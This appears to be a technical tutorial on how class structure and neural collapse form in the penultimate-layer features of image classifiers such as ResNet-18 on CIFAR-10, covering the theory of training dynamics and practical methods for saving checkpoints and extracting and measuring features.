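# How class structure forms in the penultimate layer of image classifiers during training, and how to measure it

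## What penultimate-layer features are and what changes in them during training

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer works through labelled pictures and changes the weights a little at a time to bring the network's answers closer to the labels. The last operation, called the classifier head, is usually linear and turns a list of numbers into one score per label. The list that goes into the head is the picture's penultimate-layer feature vector, or its features for short.

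Before training, an image's features are only loosely related to its label. After long training, the training images that share a label often have almost the same features. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured this end state in three families of network on seven datasets and named it neural collapse. The period in between is harder to describe because more than one kind of order appears in the features, at different times.

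### One image through ResNet-18

The standard small example is the network ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers.

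*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the family of networks that includes ResNet-18. These networks consist of blocks. Each block computes a function F of its input x and adds the input back, so its output is F(x) + x. F therefore only has to supply a correction to the input. The blocks compute F using convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights over the image and records a weighted sum at every position, and the resulting map is one channel.

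A photograph of a frog passes through the CIFAR-10 version of the network as follows.

| Step | Shape (channels × height × width) | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 3 × 32 × 32 | 3,072 |
| First convolution | 64 × 32 × 32 | 65,536 |
| Stage 1 (two blocks) | 64 × 32 × 32 | 65,536 |
| Stage 2 (two blocks) | 128 × 16 × 16 | 32,768 |
| Stage 3 (two blocks) | 256 × 8 × 8 | 16,384 |
| Stage 4 (two blocks) | 512 × 4 × 4 | 8,192 |
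| Global average pooling | 512 | 512 |
| Classifier head | 10 | 10 |

The 18 in the name is a count of layers, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) spells out: the first convolution, two convolutions in each of eight blocks, and the final linear layer. He and colleagues built the network for much larger photographs, and their version opens with a 7 × 7 convolution and a pooling step that together cut the height and width to a quarter. On a CIFAR-10 image that would leave an 8 × 8 map before the first block and a single position after the last. The variant in *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) opens instead with a 3 × 3 convolution that keeps the full 32 × 32. (The networks that He and colleagues themselves trained on CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 to ResNet-110, are a different family, so a paper's "ResNet on CIFAR-10" need not mean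 this one.)

Global average pooling replaces each of the 512 final maps with its mean. The operation comes from *Network In Network* (2013), which used one map per category and computed the final probabilities directly from the averages. ResNet-18 has a linear layer between the averages and the probabilities, and its 512 channels are not assigned to categories in advance. Pooling has no weights to train. It also discards position, so a strong response in the top left corner of a map contributes as much to the mean as an equally strong response at the bottom right.

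The 512 averages are the features. None of them is negative, because each block ends by replacing negative values with zero. Two vectors without negative entries are never more than 90 degrees apart, so researchers subtract the overall mean before comparing the directions of classes.

The head computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. In the notation of Papyan and colleagues, the features of image x are h(x) and the scores are Wh(x) + b, where W holds 512 weights for each class and b holds one constant for each class. With ten classes, the head has 5,130 parameters, out of about 11 million in the whole network by the count in *ResNet* (2025). Nearly all of the network's parameters are therefore used to compute the features.

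Papers use different names for the vector. Papyan and colleagues refer to last-layer features. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) also refer to the last layer in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, but in one experiment they use "penultimate" for the layer before it.

### Training, checkpoints and the cloud of points

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy, which measures how wrong the ten scores are. Cross-entropy converts the scores to probabilities, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of all ten exponentials, and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. If all ten scores are equal, the probability of "frog" is 0.1 and the loss is 2.30, which is close to where an untrained network starts. If the frog score exceeds the other nine by 5, the probability is 0.94 and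 the loss is 0.059. If it exceeds them by 10, the loss is 0.0004. The network answers "frog" in both of the last two cases, so accuracy is the same, but the loss differs by a factor of more than 140. Training can therefore keep changing the weights and features long after the network classifies every training image correctly.

Training updates the network's weights in small steps, each based on a batch of images. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Papyan and colleagues trained for 350 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, which makes 391 steps per epoch. Hui and colleagues count steps instead of epochs, and their 80,000 steps at the same batch size are about 205 epochs. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. A researcher can pass the same images through a series of checkpoints to see how their features change.

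Each image's features are a point in a 512-dimensional space. The 50,000 training images form one cloud of points, and the 10,000 held-out test images, which played no part in setting the weights, form another. The two clouds can look quite different at the same checkpoint. Class structure is how the labels are distributed within these clouds.

### Three meanings of class structure

Suppose that points fill a square evenly, with those in the left half labelled A and those in the right half labelled B. A straight line separates the classes without error, but there is no gap between them, so a method that looks for groups without using the labels has none to find. If the halves move apart, leaving an empty strip between them, the same method will find two groups, although each is as wide as before. If all the points in each half then move to its centre, each class becomes practically one point.

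The first arrangement is separable, the second is also clustered, and the third has collapsed. All three are loosely called class structure, so they are easy to confuse. Features that have collapsed onto well-spread centres are also separable and clustered. The reverse does not follow, because a separable class may have no gap around it, and a well-defined cluster may contain half a class or two classes.

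Separability comes first, and some of it exists before training. In an ImageNet experiment from *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022), a linear classifier using 4,096 features of ResNet-18 networks with random weights labelled 10.3% of the test images correctly. The same kind of classifier got 3.4% from the raw pixels, and guessing among the dataset's thousand classes would get 0.1%. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) found that random layers alone reduced a linear classifier's error from 8% to 2%.

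Features can form visible groups while still being far from collapse. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares two-dimensional drawings of a small network's features before and after training on cats and automobiles. Before training, the drawing shows no groups, but a point's nearest neighbour in it has the same label about 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance for two equally large classes. After training, the drawing shows two clumps and the figure is 78%, so more than one in five points are still closest to a point of the other class.

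A good classifier also does not need collapsed features. Hui and colleagues note that two networks can draw identical boundaries between the classes while only one of them has collapsed features. In their own ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the spread within classes, relative to the distance between them, fell towards zero for training images but not for test images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that in a larger network, ResNet-50, trained on photographs of birds and of celebrities, the relative spread dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) supports this with a proof that, under its assumptions, the training loss and a rescaled within-class variance converge on different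 time scales.

Separability, clustering and collapse therefore need different measurements. To measure separability, one trains a linear classifier on the frozen features and counts its errors on held-out images. To measure clustering, one groups the points without using the labels, then compares the groups with the classes. To measure collapse, one computes a ratio of within-class to between-class variation, usually NC1.

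Class structure usually forms in stages over a long training run. At the random starting weights, the features hold weak traces of the classes but form no visible groups. Broad groups of related classes separate early, before the finer classes within them, as Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) found in *Hypernym Bias*. Each class then forms its own compact group. In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) show much of this on held-out CIFAR-10 images at three checkpoints of a small convolutional network. The features have no discernible order at the start and later form a cluster for each class, with the animals and the vehicles in two larger groups. If training continues well beyond the point where the network classifies nearly every training image correctly, the features of those images shrink towards their class means.

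It seems unsafe to read a falling NC1 as proof that all variety inside a class has gone. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) computed NC1 and a topological measure of within-class variability at the same checkpoints. As training continued, NC1 fell at every layer while the topological measure rose, finishing in one deep layer at between 14 and 242 times its initial value, depending on the dataset. NC1 is a ratio, so it can fall because the classes move apart as well as because each one tightens, though that may not be the whole explanation.

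### Classes, clusters and concepts

A class is a label, and people decide what it covers; the pixels don't determine that choice. In CIFAR-10, "automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

A cluster is a dense group of points with emptier space around it. Clusters sometimes match classes very well, but not always. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) looked for density peaks in the output layer of a trained network, without using the labels, and found that each peak held images of one class. In contrast, *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* describes a ResNet-18 that formed more clusters than there were labels. It was trained on CIFAR-10 with the ten classes merged in pairs into five, such as deer with trucks, and the features within the merged classes still showed a finer grouping.

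A concept is something the network could be said to have learned, and it is the hardest of the three to pin down. Pandolfo and colleagues suggest that the centres of clusters "can be read as concept prototypes", which is a natural reading, but a cluster by itself doesn't show which property of the images makes their features similar. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) describe a network that used seasonal colour to tell tree species apart. Someone who saw the species separate in feature space could have wrongly concluded that the network had learned the shapes of oaks and maples.

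A stricter standard appears in *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering*, an article on language models. It defines a feature as a direction tied to a property "that is both interpretable to humans and useful to the model". A cluster of frog images may pass the first test at a glance. The second requires evidence about what the rest of the network does with it. (The word "feature" here means a single direction in the space, while penultimate-layer features are the whole vector of 512 numbers. Both uses are common.)

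### Why researchers follow features as well as accuracy

Accuracy is a coarse measure of what goes on inside a trained network, which is what interpretability research studies. The ResNet-18 of Papyan and colleagues had a test accuracy of 88.72% on CIFAR-10 when its training error first reached zero and 89.44% at the last epoch. The training features continued to collapse throughout that period, even though test accuracy rose by only 0.72 percentage points.

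Such changes can matter for later uses of the network. Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell only animals from objects, saved checkpoints during training, and then trained each checkpoint further on eight of the original classes. More collapsed checkpoints reached lower accuracy on the eight classes. In the extreme case where all animals, seen or unseen, shared one feature vector, no classifier using those features could tell a cat from a horse, however accurately the network separated animals from objects.

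Tracking features over time can also expose problems in the data. Fröhlich and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden layers of their networks at successive epochs and recorded which classes the classifiers confused. Early on, a few dominant classes attracted most of the errors, and the order of the training images influenced the network's predictions. This class-by-class view revealed the seasonal bias in the tree images. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) tracks individual directions across the checkpoints of a vision transformer, a different type of image network, and sorts them into class-specific, superclass-specific and other. Much of the available material still covers only fully trained networks. The collection that Pandolfo and colleagues released holds features from about 1,700 networks, all recorded at the end of training, and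 they leave the changes across epochs to future work.

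## Why training on labels draws features of the same class together

Cross-entropy only penalizes a low probability for the correct label, and has no term for groups or for distances between features. Features of the same class gather anyway. The simplest way to see why is to work out which way training would move one feature vector to lower the loss if it could adjust that vector directly.

### The pull on one feature vector

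Let h be the features of an image with label y. For each class k, let w_k be the head's weights (the classifier vector), z_k = w_k·h + b_k the score and p_k the probability. The cross-entropy loss is then

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_k exp(z_k).

Raising the score of a wrong class k increases the loss at the rate p_k, and raising the correct score changes it at the rate p_y − 1. Each score changes with h at the rate w_k. The chain rule combines these rates, and a gradient step, which goes downhill, moves h in the direction

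w_y − Σ_k p_k w_k.

This is the correct class's vector, w_y, minus the average of all the classifier vectors, weighted by their probabilities. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) splits the same expression into a pull towards w_y, of size 1 − p_y, and a push away from each wrong class's vector, of size p_k. Both shrink towards zero as p_y approaches 1.

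Suppose a classifier has two classes with vectors w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (−1, 0) and no bias terms, and an image of class 1 has features h = (0.5, 1). The scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so the probability of class 1 is 0.731. The probability-weighted average of the classifier vectors is (0.462, 0), and the descent direction for h is w_1 minus this average, or (0.538, 0). With a step size of 1, h moves to (1.038, 1), which raises the probability to 0.889 and cuts the loss from 0.313 to 0.118. The next step moves h less than half as far.

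The second coordinate has not moved because neither classifier vector uses it. The loss is similarly limited in ResNet-18. The probabilities sum to 1, so the direction in which the loss moves a feature vector is always a combination of differences between classifier vectors, and ten vectors have at most nine independent differences. At any moment, the loss therefore has no gradient along at least 503 of the 512 dimensions.

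Weight decay penalizes the squared size of the weights, shrinking them slightly at every step. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) applies such a penalty to the features themselves, which adds −ωh to the direction, where ω is the strength of the penalty. With ω = 0.1, the direction in the example becomes (0.488, −0.1). Over many steps the second coordinate shrinks to zero, and the first settles near 1.32, where the pull and the shrinkage balance. If the head stays fixed, every image of class 1 ends at (1.32, 0), wherever it started, because the calculation uses nothing about the image except its label.

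In practice the head trains too. By the same derivation, each class-1 image moves w_1 towards its features, here by 0.269 × (0.5, 1), and images of other classes move w_1 away from theirs. If a large second coordinate were typical of class 1, the head would develop a weight on it, and the gradient of the loss would then change that coordinate of the features too.

### Similar images move together

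In a real network, training changes h only by changing the weights. The same weights produce the features of every image, so a step on one frog image also moves the features of other frogs and, to some extent, those of deer and trucks.

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, worked out how far such side effects reach. For a network f with a single output, a small step with learning rate η on image x changes the output for another image x′ by about

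−η (∂L/∂f) ⟨∇f(x′), ∇f(x)⟩,

where ∇f(x) lists how sensitive the output for x is to each weight. The inner product is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. In a two-layer network with random weights, it grows with the similarity of the two inputs and with the number of hidden units that are active for both. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) illustrates this with a football: a training step on a basketball shifts the football's features more than a step on a tree does.

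He and Su tested the idea on artificial point sets. The further a point lay from the training example, the less its prediction changed, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.92 in two experiments. In linear networks of the same size, the correlations were only −0.48 and −0.14. They also combined two CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and dogs, under one label and trained a network to distinguish them from images of other classes. A clustering method could partly recover the two original classes from how much each training step on one image changed the predictions for the others.

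The label sets the direction of the pull, and resemblance between images affects how widely each pull spreads, so images with the same label don't all move together. The evidence is somewhat indirect for features early in training, because He and Su measured changes in the output and got their best clusters from networks they had already trained.

### Features as free variables

The opposite simplification is to leave the images out. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) introduced a model in which each training image's feature vector is a free variable, which training can place anywhere. The justification is that a large network is flexible enough to give its training images almost any features. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied the version closest to ordinary training, which minimizes

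(average cross-entropy) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖².

Here H holds all the feature vectors, ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, and the three λ's set the strength of the weight decay.

At the minimum, all feature vectors of a class are identical, because any arrangement with spread inside a class can be improved by replacing each vector with the class mean. The average loss cannot rise, since cross-entropy is a convex function of h, and the sum of squared lengths falls by exactly the amount of within-class variation.

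The class means also have a fixed arrangement. Zhu and colleagues proved that, if the classes are equally large and the feature dimension is at least the number of classes, the means at the minimum are multiples of the classifier vectors, and both form a simplex equiangular tight frame. This is a set of C vectors of equal length in which every pair has cosine −1/(C−1). Papyan and colleagues give the standard form as the columns of √(C/(C−1)) (I − 11ᵀ/C), where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. Rotating or rescaling the whole set gives another simplex equiangular tight frame.

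C vectors with equal lengths and equal angles between them are spread as far apart as possible when the cosine between each pair is −1/(C−1). If each vector has length 1 and every pair has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C−1)c. This cannot be negative, so c is at least −1/(C−1). At this minimum, two vectors point in opposite directions, three form angles of 120 degrees, and four point to the corners of a tetrahedron. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees.

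ResNet-18's class means have no negative entries, so the cosine between two of them cannot be negative until they are centred by subtracting their average. If ten class means are perpendicular and have length 1, centring gives them inner products of −0.1 and squared lengths of 0.9, so the cosine between any two is −1/9.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that, with more feature dimensions than classes, every local minimum of their objective is a global minimum. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the objective decreases in some direction, and gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes such points. This helps explain why Papyan and colleagues measured nearly the same end state in quite different networks.

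Without weight decay, the objective has no minimum. Once the scores classify every training image correctly, doubling the features and the head lowers the loss, and each further doubling lowers it again. Weight decay penalizes their length, and the simplex gives the largest gap between correct and incorrect scores for a given total length. Ordinary training penalizes the network's weights, not its features. Zhu and colleagues defend penalizing the features instead on the grounds that, for bounded inputs, small weights keep the features small.

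*Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that unconstrained features can approach the simplex arrangement under cross-entropy without weight decay, so decay isn't strictly necessary for collapse. Progress slows exponentially as the scores grow, and the features can stay near a different arrangement for a very long time. With eight or more classes, some starting points lead away from the simplex at first, though small random starting values seem to avoid this. The proof requires a special starting arrangement and a power-of-two number of classes, so it doesn't cover CIFAR-10, which has ten.

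It also matters that the classes are equally large, as they are in CIFAR-10. In a very unbalanced dataset, the push from the many images of other classes makes up most of the update to a rare class's vector. Two rare classes then receive nearly the same push, and Yang and colleagues explain that the two classes' vectors can end up almost identical. In their version of the model, fixing the head as a simplex before training prevents this, and the features converge to the simplex even when class sizes differ.

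### Why within-class variation can fall later than the loss

The loss gradient shrinks once the network fits the labels, while weight decay continues at the same rate. If the loss gradient for a weight is zero, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the weight takes about 20,000 steps to fall to 37% of its starting value, or 51 epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Variation that only weight decay can remove therefore disappears slowly.

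The theorem on separate time scales in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* makes this precise for a network with real inputs. It measures within-class variance after dividing the features by their greatest length, so that rescaling them has no effect. Up to constants, the training loss falls below a small threshold ε₁ within

(1/η) log(1/ε₁) steps,

and the rescaled variance falls to about ε₁ + ε₂, where ε₂ is another small threshold, within

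(1/(λη)) log(1/ε₂) steps.

Halving the weight decay doubles the second number and leaves the first unchanged.

Both numbers are upper limits, so collapse could happen sooner. The theorem assumes squared error instead of cross-entropy, a smooth activation function, layers that narrow in a particular way and special initial weights, so it does not apply directly to ResNet-18. In an experiment in the same paper, a four-layer network was trained on handwritten digits from unusually large initial weights. Stronger weight decay made the variance fall earlier, as predicted. The fall coincided with a late rise in test accuracy, well after the network had fitted the training set.

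Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, found a related order of events without varying the decay. They split the squared error into a part for the arrangement of the class means, a part for the spread around them, and a remainder that soon became negligible. Across three kinds of network and five datasets, the part for the class means generally fell fastest, meaning that the networks first spread the means out and then compressed each class.

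Collapse can also develop in stages without weight decay when the loss is cross-entropy. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves this for a two-layer network with small initial weights. Early in training, the hidden units turn towards the data, which makes features of different classes perpendicular. Later, the features of each class approach a single line, though they can still differ in length.

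This result requires any two images of the same class to have a positive inner product, and any two of different classes to have a negative one. Raw pixel values are never negative, so unprocessed photographs cannot meet this condition. Even after centring, images of a frog and a deer on the same green background could easily have a positive inner product.

### Why broad distinctions should form first

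None of this explains why animals would separate from vehicles before cats separate from dogs. The most useful theory for explaining that order studies networks simple enough to solve exactly. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) removed the nonlinear steps from a network but kept its layers, so two weight matrices turn an input x into the output W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but training two is different because the update to each depends on the current size of the other.

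They assumed squared error and whitened inputs, meaning inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable. Everything the network can learn is then in the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each of which pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the targets and has a strength s. If the initial weights are small and suitably aligned, each mode develops independently. Its learned strength a follows

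τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is one over the learning rate. Growth is proportional to a, so a mode that starts near zero stays there for a while, rises quickly and then levels off at s. To get from a small value ε to within ε of s takes a time of (τ/s) log(s/ε). A mode with twice the strength needs roughly half the time.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applies this to a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a slightly simplified version, each item has one property of its own, the two animals share "can move" and the two plants share "has roots". The animal–plant mode then has strength √3 (about 1.73), and the bird–fish and tree–flower modes have strength 1. Starting from ε = 0.001, the network learns the animal–plant distinction by 4.3τ and the finer ones by 6.9τ. A network with one weight matrix would need 7.5τ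 for the animal–plant distinction and 6.9τ for the finer ones, so the deeper network learns the broad distinction first because it has more than one layer.

The hidden features develop on the same schedule. An item's position along a mode is proportional to √a, so before the bird–fish mode grows, the canary and the salmon have almost identical features, far from those of the oak and the rose. The canary's and salmon's features separate as that mode grows.

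In this example, the canary and the salmon share a target, but CIFAR-10 has ten separate labels, and "cat" is as different from "dog" as it is from "truck". The CIFAR-10 labels therefore contain no hierarchy, and any advantage for broad distinctions has to come from the images. Garrod and colleagues point out that the unconstrained-features model is a two-layer linear network in which every image has its own separate input. With equally large classes and squared error, all the class distinctions in that network have equal strength, so from a small, even start they should all form together. But photographs of cats and dogs resemble each other, and a network can use what they have in common to tell animals from vehicles. That would make the animal–vehicle mode stronger, which fits the order that Malashin and colleagues observed.

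Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved a model that includes both kinds of similarity. Its four classes are red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. The features contain a shape mode, a colour mode and an interaction mode, which separates red squares and blue circles from the other two classes. Each mode grows at a rate proportional to the product of its strengths in the inputs and the targets.

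They measured the cosine between two directions in feature space: from circles to squares among the red images, and from circles to squares among the blue ones. A cosine of 1 means that the network represents shape in the same way for both colours. If ν_x and ν_y are the strength of the interaction mode relative to the shape mode in the inputs and in the targets, the cosine ends at

(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

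Separate labels for shape and colour have ν_y = 0, so the cosine ends at 1 whatever the images look like. Ordinary classification, with one label for each of the four combinations, has ν_y = 1. If the interaction mode in the images is a quarter as strong as the shape mode, the cosine ends at 1/3, whereas in a simplex it would be 0. The model agrees with the simplex only when ν_x is also 1, meaning that the images favour neither mode. So in this model, some of the resemblance between images remains in the features at the end of training.

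The equations also show how NC1 could fall without any class tightening. All images of a class have the same label, so within-class variation has zero strength in the targets. It stays at its starting level while the differences between classes grow.

### Testing the theories against each other

The unconstrained-features model does not include the images, so it predicts that features will cluster at the vertices of a simplex, one per label, for any labelling of the training set, even a random one. Zhu and colleagues report that sufficiently large networks collapse when trained on random labels, which supports the model as an account of the end state of training. The images in a tight cluster therefore need not have anything in common beyond their label.

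The model doesn't describe held-out images either, because it includes features only for training images. It also places "cat" exactly as far from "dog" as from "truck". If a trained network's features place cats closer to dogs than to trucks, either the model leaves out the cause, such as the similarity of the images, or training stopped before the minimum.

Linear-network theory does include the images, but only under strong assumptions about the data and the initial weights. It assumes whitened inputs, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values. It also assumes that the weights start out aligned with the modes of the data, which they do not in practice, and that the network is linear, whereas ResNet-18 has a nonlinear step in every block. Breaking some of these assumptions may matter little. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, the formula remained a reasonable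 approximation for linear networks with small random initial weights, and a nonlinear network learned the same hierarchical task in a similar way, though they warned that this similarity probably depends on the task.

Yang, Saxe and Latham needed two strong assumptions: the head is always optimal for the current features, and the data are symmetric between the two shapes and between the two colours. When they extended the theory to networks with ReLU, the nonlinear step that sets negative values to zero, the images mattered more and the targets less than in the linear case. They also trained a deep convolutional network on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. The cosine for shape did not rise steadily during training, and it levelled off well below 1.

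## Saving checkpoints, extracting features and measuring the untrained network

Theories of class structure predict the order of events during training, which a finished network does not record. Testing them requires extracting features in the same way at many points in a single training run, and taking the same measurement on the untrained network.

### When to save checkpoints

Save the random starting weights first. Many training scripts save only at the end of an epoch, so this checkpoint is easy to miss.

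The network changes fastest in the first steps of training. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) followed a ResNet-20 through its first 4,000 steps on CIFAR-10, or about ten epochs. In the first ten steps, the gradients were very large, many weights changed sign, and the network moved rapidly away from its starting point. The gradients shrank to a minimum around step 200, then rose to a stable level by step 500. Accuracy was 55% after one epoch and nearly 80% by step 2,000, compared with 91.5% at the end of training. Random guessing gives 10%, so more than half of the total gain came before the first end-of-epoch checkpoint.

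The network after one epoch is also a poor substitute for the randomly initialized network. Frankle and colleagues took pruned networks, which have many of their weights removed, and shuffled the step-500 values of the remaining weights within each layer. Training from the shuffled values worked no better than training from the original starting values, so the arrangement of the weights already mattered by step 500.

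*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* tracked the intrinsic dimension of features, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary locally, in a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs. The largest changes came in the first 13 epochs, but the layers near the output continued to adjust until the end. Researchers don't agree on when the early phase ends. A table in *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance* (2025) lists estimates for CIFAR that range from 10–20 epochs to 25–100, depending on what the researchers measured.

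Roughly logarithmic spacing suits this pattern, with each checkpoint at about twice the step number of the one before. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) uses such spacing for language models, selecting 29 of each model's 154 available checkpoints, including step 0 and the last step, 143,000. Wide gaps between checkpoints can affect the results. When *Mode Dynamics* (2026) repeated an analysis of a small network with checkpoints up to 1,000 steps apart instead of 100, the main directions of change it identified became less stable.

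Later in training, extra checkpoints are needed around cuts in the learning rate. Many training recipes cut the rate tenfold at fixed epochs, as Frankle and colleagues did at epochs 80 and 120 of 160. The smaller steps let the weights settle, and the loss often falls sharply soon afterwards. A checkpoint just before each cut and a few shortly after it help to distinguish this sudden change from gradual learning.

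The other period is the terminal phase, which can be long. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained a network with cross-entropy for 600 epochs. The network classified every training image correctly from epoch 10, but NC1 never fell below 0.076. Rupa's usual threshold for collapse was 0.01, and reaching it required switching to squared error. Papyan and colleagues did observe collapse with cross-entropy and a different optimizer, so the number of epochs needed varies considerably between set-ups.

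For a 350-epoch run on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and two learning-rate cuts, a reasonable schedule is:

| Part of the run | Checkpoints | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Step 0 | 1 |
| First epoch (391 steps) | Steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 | 9 |
| Early and middle epochs | Ends of epochs 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20, 30, 50, 80 | 10 |
| Learning-rate cuts | Just before each cut, then one and five epochs after | 6 |
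| Terminal phase | First epoch with practically no training errors, then four more up to epoch 350 | 5 |

At four bytes for each of ResNet-18's 11.2 million parameters, a checkpoint takes about 45 MB, and all 31 take about 1.4 GB.

### Extracting features from the same images in the same way

Using the same images at every checkpoint keeps differences between samples from mixing with changes in the network. Using equal numbers from each class keeps any one class from dominating the overall mean. Training images and held-out images belong in separate files, because features can collapse for the training images without collapsing for the held-out ones. Storing an identifier with each feature vector, as Pandolfo and colleagues do in their collection, makes it possible to match the features of one image across networks.

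Features should be extracted without data augmentation, the random alteration of images during training. Random crops would add to the spread within each class, and the same checkpoint would give different features on each pass. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses a common form of augmentation for training. It pads each image by four pixels on every side, cuts out a random 32 × 32 square and mirrors the result half the time. For all the images it measures, it uses fixed preprocessing without these changes. The colour channels should still be rescaled during extraction, since the network was trained on rescaled images.

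Rupa trained on CIFAR-10 without augmentation because augmentation increases within-class variation and holds back collapse. The crops and flips in *ShiftGuard* allow 81 positions and two orientations, so the network sees an image exactly as stored only about once in 162 epochs. The training log records accuracy on the augmented images, which can therefore differ from accuracy on the stored ones. The errors used to find the start of the terminal phase should be counted on the same unaltered images that supply the features.

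The network should be in evaluation mode, which makes its output for an image repeatable, and its weights should not be updated. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) also checks that the weights are exactly the same before and after it trains classifiers on the frozen features. This check takes little compute and catches accidental changes to the weights, which would otherwise be hard to notice.

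The features for the full training set take 50,000 × 512 × 4 bytes, or about 102 MB per checkpoint. The 10,000 test images add about 20 MB, so 31 checkpoints need about 3.8 GB. Two-byte numbers would halve this, but they hold only about three significant digits. Late in training, the differences between images of one class may be too small to record at that precision.

### The batch-normalization trap

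ResNet-18's batch-normalization layers subtract a mean from each channel, divide by a standard deviation, then apply a learned scale and shift. In training mode, the mean and variance come from the current batch, so an image's features depend on the other images in the batch. In evaluation mode, the layers use running averages of the mean and variance from earlier training batches.

Those averages are unreliable at the earliest checkpoints. They start at a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and at each step the usual PyTorch setting keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new batch's value. After t steps, the starting values still have a weight of 0.9ᵗ, which is 35% at step 10, 3% at step 32 and 0.1% at step 64. If a channel has a steady variance of 9, its running variance at step 10 is only about 6.2, so the layer divides by 2.5 instead of 3 and its output is 20% too large. Such errors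 can multiply from layer to layer. The averages are also based on the weights from several steps ago, which matters most while the weights are changing fast.

At step 0, the running averages in batch normalization contain no information about the images. As *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* points out, batch normalization with its default starting values has no effect in evaluation mode. The first training step, however, uses the statistics of a real batch. An untrained network therefore computes different features in evaluation mode than it does in the first training step, and part of an apparent change between step 0 and step 100 could come from the normalization alone.

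The remedy is to recompute the averages for each checkpoint:

1. Load a copy of the checkpoint and reset its running averages.
2. Switch the copy to training mode and pass a few thousand training images through it in large, mixed batches, without updating the weights. Give every batch equal weight in the averages.
3. Switch to evaluation mode and extract the features.

The batches must mix the classes, because a batch of only frog images would give the mean and variance for frogs alone. Every checkpoint, including the late ones, should be measured with the same images and batch size so that the method does not change during the run.

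### Centring and scaling

It is better to store the raw features and process them afterwards. Because ResNet-18's features are never negative, their shared mean can be large enough to push the cosine between two raw vectors close to 1. For example, if two class means are (11, 9) and (9, 11), their raw cosine is 0.98, so the classes look almost the same. Subtracting the overall mean, (10, 10), leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which point in opposite directions.

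Each checkpoint needs its own overall mean, computed from the training images and subtracted from both the training and held-out features. *Diffusion Operator Geometry of Feedforward Representations* (2026) notes that centring affects angles but not distances between points. A nearest-neighbour search by ordinary distance therefore gives the same result with or without centring.

Scaling each vector to length 1, after centring, is appropriate when only direction matters, for example in a nearest-neighbour search by cosine. Collapse should be measured without this scaling, which removes differences in length within a class. It would make a class whose features lie along one line but differ in length, as in Min and colleagues' two-layer network, look fully collapsed. If the overall size of the features differs between checkpoints, dividing all the features at a checkpoint by one common number,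 such as their root-mean-square length, corrects for this while preserving the differences between images.

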